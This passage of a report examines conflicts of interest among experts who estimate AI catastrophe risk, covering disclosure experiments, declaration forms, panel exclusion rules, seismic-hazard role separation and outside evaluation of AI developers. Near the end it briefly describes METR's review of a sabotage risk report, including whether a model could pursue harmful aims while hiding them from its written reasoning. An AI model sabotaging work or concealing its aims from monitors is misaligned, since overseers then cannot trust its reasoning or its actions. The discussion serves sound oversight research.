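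Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for 147 students and six jars. The jars' true values averaged $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

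Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, but disclosure had raised the advice by $4. The estimators who knew made larger errors and earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, though the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

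An adviser who discloses her stake may exaggerate her advice because she expects the listener to discount it. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports stronger evidence for reduced guilt, since participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence that advisers exaggerate to offset the expected discount was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

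The coin experiment has a flaw, because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, and the errors were larger only because individual guesses varied more. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore included a study with house prices, which people judge better. According to Cain, 261 people took part, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly when the conflict was disclosed, but they still earned less than those not told of the conflict.

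The same thing could make a correction too small on the hypothetical panel. Suppose employee B believes the risk is 5.8% but reports a third of the odds, which gives 2%. If disclosure doubled her distortion in log-odds, she would report a ninth of the odds, or 0.7%. An assessor who expected the usual distortion and tripled the odds would only get back to 2%.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to follow it. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers got a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Among choosers whose conflicted adviser recommended the worse lottery, 52% took it when they didn't know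 about the conflict and 81% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict.

Part of the reason is that, after a disclosure, people worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this worry whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small. It weakened when an outside source disclosed the conflict. People were also less likely to follow bad advice if they decided in private or had time to think. A regulator should therefore get B's declaration from the panel's organiser, not from B in person, and should decide what to do with B's estimate after she has left.

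### Readers who know who paid

An assessor reading a written estimate is under less social pressure, but may not know how much to discount it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funder. When a summary named industry as the funder, the odds of a higher rating for rigour were 37% lower than when it named no funder, and the odds of greater confidence in the results were 29% lower. The odds that physicians would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

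The discount for confidence is roughly the right size if Cochrane's comparison of company-funded and other studies is a fair guide. Removing the excess of favourable results in that comparison would mean multiplying by about 0.59. The match is loose, though, because the discount is based on readers' ratings and the 0.59 on trial results.

The physicians discounted industry trials equally at every level of rigour. The editor of the journal that published the study objected that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of its full report. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the physicians, because a company can leave a bad trial unpublished without making its published trials look less rigorous. The defence seems right for a reader who has only a summary, but it is weaker for one who can examine the protocol and the data.

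The physicians also knew that the study was about funding, which may have made them more sceptical than usual. Other studies found that disclosure had little effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic as no less reliable or relevant when they knew that industry had paid for it, even though they were critical of the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that reporting either one greatly changed general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

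*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) is the best test outside the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal to see or not see the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. On a five-point scale, reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, so disclosure didn't lower the scores much. Yet reviewers believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about.

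A reviewer might reasonably give a well-run study the same score regardless of who paid for it, because the score measures the manuscript's quality, not the probability that its conclusion is true. An assessor who has only expert B's estimate of 2% can't judge the quality of the work behind it, so she needs the declaration of interests more and has less to check it against.

Warnings may fail even when they state the direction of the bias. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up, others that the person was trying to push them down, and others that it was random. Their answers shifted towards the figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. An assessor should therefore write down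 her own estimate before she opens B's.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works much better when people can still give up the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help others estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled. When advisers couldn't avoid a payment that rewarded high estimates, disclosure made things worse, and their advice was 92 dots too high instead of 29. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between that kind of payment and one for accuracy:

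| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average excess in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Estimates within 10 dots of the truth | 14% | 35% |

Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was voluntary but the other person would learn if the adviser had said nothing.

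This is encouraging for evaluators who can refuse a developer's money and for former employees who can sell their shares before joining a panel. A and B can't leave their employer as easily, but the company could promise that their pay and promotion won't depend on the release.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that people also put less weight on conflicted advice when they had a second, unconflicted opinion, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict, received both opinions at once, and could see a clear bias in the conflicted one. Other researchers have had some success with penalties for biased advisers and with many rounds of feedback, but neither is easy to arrange for a forecast about catastrophe. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but experts on a panel usually don't compete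 for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that many experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An employee who sincerely believes her low risk estimate gives listeners no such clue.

Disclosure can inform a correction if it reaches an assessor who already has a method for using it, such as the bias model, and if it shows which way the stake pushes the expert's estimate and roughly how strongly. A line at the end of a report saying that "some contributors work for AI companies" meets neither condition. It leaves readers to guess the correction and lets the company tell later critics that it disclosed the interest.

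### What a usable disclosure contains

Disclosure for AI experts could start with the form that more than 5,400 medical journals use. John and colleagues quote two of its questions, which cover support for the work itself and financial relationships over the previous 36 months, including employment, grants, patents, royalties and shares. An assessor who wants to use an AI expert's estimate in a calculation also needs to know what the expert has seen, what she is free to say, and how she came to be asked.

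| Item | What the expert or organiser should state | How the assessor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Company, team, and any part in building the model or its safeguards | Sets the direction of the bias and shows who is likely to share it |
| Equity and vesting | Approximate value, how much has vested, and when the rest vests or can be sold | Indicates how much a decision could gain or cost the expert |
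| Past employment | Employers over the past five years, and any shares kept | Identifies former staff, whose interests may run either way |
| Grants | Main funders and their share of the expert's budget | Does the same for academics and campaigners |
| Limits on speech | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, and whether an employer reviews the answers | Shows whether silence or reassurance means anything |
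| Evidence seen | Tests, incidents and reports behind the estimate, including confidential ones | Prevents double counting and may justify more weight |
| Choice of respondents | Who picked them, from what list, and how many declined | Shows how much their agreement is worth |

Suppose B declares only that she works for the developer. The assessor can only guess that her interests favour a low estimate. Now suppose she also declares that she holds $2 million in shares, a third of which vest a month after the planned release, that the only evidence she has seen is one internal test report, and that her manager suggested her for the panel. If delaying the release would cut the share price by 5%, she would lose about $100,000 from a delay, and a small prize for accuracy won't outweigh that. The assessor should also count the test report once, however many employees rely on it, and ask whom the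 manager didn't suggest.

Such a declaration could identify B even without her name. One solution is tiered disclosure, which Jackson and colleagues recommend for AI risk modelling generally. The organiser could hold the full declarations, show them to the people who set the weights, and publish only broad bands for each group. It should check what it can against contracts and public records, since an expert may forget an old grant.

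### Rules that keep people out

Public bodies that rely on scientific advice differ on when experts with a stake in the outcome should disclose it, step aside or take another role. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the safety of foods and pesticides, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the European Commission's AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models.

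| Body | Who has to stay out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA (policy of 2017) | People with investments in affected companies, or who worked for or advised one on the panel's subject in the previous two years | They can answer questions as "hearing experts" but can't draft or vote |
| IPCC (policy of 2011) | People with a current interest that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage | They can take part if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage and publish the conflict |
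| US drug advisory committees | Members with a financial interest in the matter | The FDA can grant a waiver if it needs the member's expertise enough |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone who isn't independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | The act contains no waiver for this requirement |

Under these rules, EFSA would hear A and B but not let them vote, and the EU's AI panel wouldn't admit them. The IPCC might admit them, since employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have been IPCC authors. Its policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions that bring the holder no personal gain. The IPCC handles strong opinions by choosing author teams with a range of views.

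The AI Act's test mainly concerns ties to AI providers. If outsider D earned his living from a campaign against AI development, he could still be independent of every provider. The act also requires panel members to be objective and to publish a declaration of interests, so the Commission could turn D down on those grounds. But that would depend on someone's judgement, whereas a rule about employers applies to A and B automatically. The act also doesn't set a waiting period for former employees, which matters because people in this field often move between companies, universities and institutes.

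### What exclusion costs

The bias model gives a rough price for leaving A and B out. Its earlier estimates, which assumed that employees understate the odds about threefold, look like this with their ranges of uncertainty:

| Treatment of the employees | Probability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 14.3% | 4% to 40% |
| Included, size of the bias uncertain | 10.6% | 3.5% to 28% |
| Included, well informed and size of the bias known | 5.3% | 2.9% to 9.5% |

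An assessor who can only guess how biased employees are can't make much use of their estimates, so excluding them loses little information. Excluding them loses much more once test questions or other evidence have established the size of the bias.

Some institutions won't correct or reweight anyone's estimate, perhaps because they couldn't defend the numbers in court. They can either average all four log-odds or average only the outsiders'. If the employees, A and B, share a bias of b in log-odds, including them shifts the average by b/2 but halves its variance from 1/2 to 1/4. This lowers the expected squared error if b²/4 + 1/4 is less than 1/2, or b is less than 1. Such an institution should therefore exclude the employees if it thinks their bias distorts the odds by a factor of more than about 2.7. This assumes that the outsiders have no bias and that neither group knows more than the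 other.

The calculation leaves out two effects of excluding A and B. The public may be more willing to accept the result, even if it is less accurate. The panel also loses the people who could point out that the others have misunderstood a test, much as US drug committees lost expertise when a law effectively shut out members with conflicts of interest.

An excluded expert can still contribute in another role. EFSA's hearing experts do this, as have industry representatives on US drug committees, who speak but don't vote. In April 2025, however, the FDA announced that it would limit company employees' membership on its committees where the law allowed. Earthquake specialists have developed the idea of separate roles much further.

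### Advocates and evaluators in earthquake studies

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed widely. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had a very large effect on its average. The US government and the industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that the main difficulties came more from how studies used their experts than from seismology.

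The committee's answer was to separate jobs that an ordinary panel gives to the same person:

- Resource experts present data and explain their limits, without arguing for a conclusion.
- Proponents argue for a particular model or interpretation, usually their own.
- Evaluators question both, test the competing models against the data, and form the probabilities.
- Peer reviewers follow the study from the start, and say whether the evaluators have considered the full range of views and justified their choices.

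*Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guidance. In one of the more demanding kinds of study, the evaluators hold three workshops. They review the available data at the first, hear proponents defend rival models at the second, and present their preliminary model for criticism at the third. The same person can be a proponent one day and an evaluator another, but must make clear which role they are in.

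Evaluators try to construct a distribution that covers the technically defensible interpretations, rather than simply voting for the model they like best. They give more weight to the better-supported interpretations and take responsibility for the result. Proponents' estimates aren't averaged, so an extreme proponent can move the distribution only by persuading the evaluators with reasons, in front of knowledgeable people who disagree.

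This suits an expert with a stake. Nobody needs to decide whether A is sincere before letting her speak, and she doesn't have to pretend to be neutral. Being labelled a "proponent" might encourage her to exaggerate, as disclosure did in the coin-jar study, but exaggerating is riskier for her when a rival has the same data and can reply.

### How an AI panel could do the same

For the hypothetical panel, the procedure might run as follows:

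1. The organiser appoints four evaluators who don't work for or hold shares in an AI developer and haven't campaigned about AI. They might be a nuclear risk analyst, a statistician, a computer security researcher and someone who models disasters for an insurer.
2. The evaluators define the catastrophe precisely. Each writes down a private first estimate before hearing anyone else's number.
3. The developer hands over its test records, including failed and abandoned tests. Its engineers explain them as resource experts.
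4. A and B argue that the risk is low, and C and D argue that it is high. Both sides work from the same records and question each other.
5. The evaluators estimate, discuss and estimate again, as in an ordinary elicitation, but see one another's answers without names.
6. Peer reviewers, who have attended throughout, publish their comments with the result.

Suppose the evaluators finish at 3%, 5%, 6% and 9%. Their average in log-odds gives 5.4%. The organiser could then report everyone by role and affiliation:

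| Group | Role | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Set the panel's probability | 5.4% |
| Developer's employees | Proponents | 1.4% |
| Outsiders | Proponents | 14.3% |

The regulator would use the 5.4%, but she could see from the other rows how far each side's estimate is from it. If the evaluators had estimated 1.5%, she might ask whether the developer's staff had been better prepared. Readers could also rerun the calculation with their own weights, which they can't do with only a single pooled figure.

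B must be able to say 10% without her manager finding out, so the organiser should keep the record of who gave which estimate and give the company neither the names nor the estimates. Readers still need to know the experts' affiliations, because they can't correct for a shared bias without them. These aims conflict when there are only two employees. If the organiser publishes their average log-odds of −4.24, A can double it, subtract her own −4.60 and recover B's 2%. Publishing averages only for groups of at least five would make that much harder. Combining staff from several developers would make it easier to reach five, but it would mix people judging their own company's model with people judging a rival's.

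The biggest obstacle is finding evaluators. Seismology has many specialists who can assess a model they didn't build. People who understand both frontier AI and a field such as biological weapons are much rarer, and many of them work for developers. The evaluators above would need weeks of teaching, partly from the people whose claims they were judging. Time is another obstacle, because a full seismic study can take years and developers release new models every few months. A standing group that updated one assessment with each release would be more practical than a new panel every time.

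Separate roles don't remove the influence of whoever pays for the study. For example, the owner of a nuclear plant often pays for its seismic hazard study. The result is protected because the regulator knows the procedure, outside reviewers watch it and the owner doesn't choose the answer.

### Who checks AI developers now?

AI has a few partial versions of this arrangement. One of the most detailed is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In SSHAC's terms, Anthropic was the proponent and METR was something between an evaluator and a peer reviewer.

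METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and evidence behind an earlier safety ruling. It interviewed key employees and asked whether any staff had raised whistleblower concerns about the report or its supporting material. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on in its assessment.

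METR's review came early enough to change Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. METR also found that the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report were justified removals on balance, but it recommended a summary of how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. Anthropic added information on this.

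METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could pursue harmful aims without revealing them in its written reasoning, which METR thought possible but unlikely. Readers have to take part of this on trust, since METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. METR also didn't give its own probability, so an assessor would have to ask what "very low" means before pooling its judgement with other estimates.

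METR's later review of Anthropic's staff survey shows the value of such access, because readers without it couldn't have found the miscounted answer. But these reviews depend on the developer's consent. Jackson and colleagues note that several regulatory frameworks call for assessments of serious AI risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

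In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that includes METR, published its first standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A small evaluator can cite the standard when a developer offers worse terms, but if it insists on those conditions, it can still lose the work to an evaluator that doesn't.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see incidents and abandoned tests that a visiting reviewer wouldn't know to ask about. But they would also spend their working days with the people they were evaluating. If Moore, Tetlock and colleagues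 are right that conflicts of interest influence people gradually, an evaluator will be less independent in her third year than in her first month. US rules make the lead partner on a public company's audit rotate off after five years for much the same reason.

Auditors have an obvious stake in their findings when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report emissions as within the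 limit when they were above it, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in pay.

Most of the remedy would apply to AI evaluations, although pollution readings are easier to repeat than judgements about AI catastrophe. Developers could pay into a fund controlled by a regulator, which could also assign the evaluators. METR avoids part of the problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits, and it still depends on the companies for access.

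Nuclear regulation addresses both inspectors' pay and their access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, reassigns them after at most seven years, and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. The inspectors have a legal right to enter the plants, whereas an AI developer that voluntarily admits evaluators can also ask them to leave.
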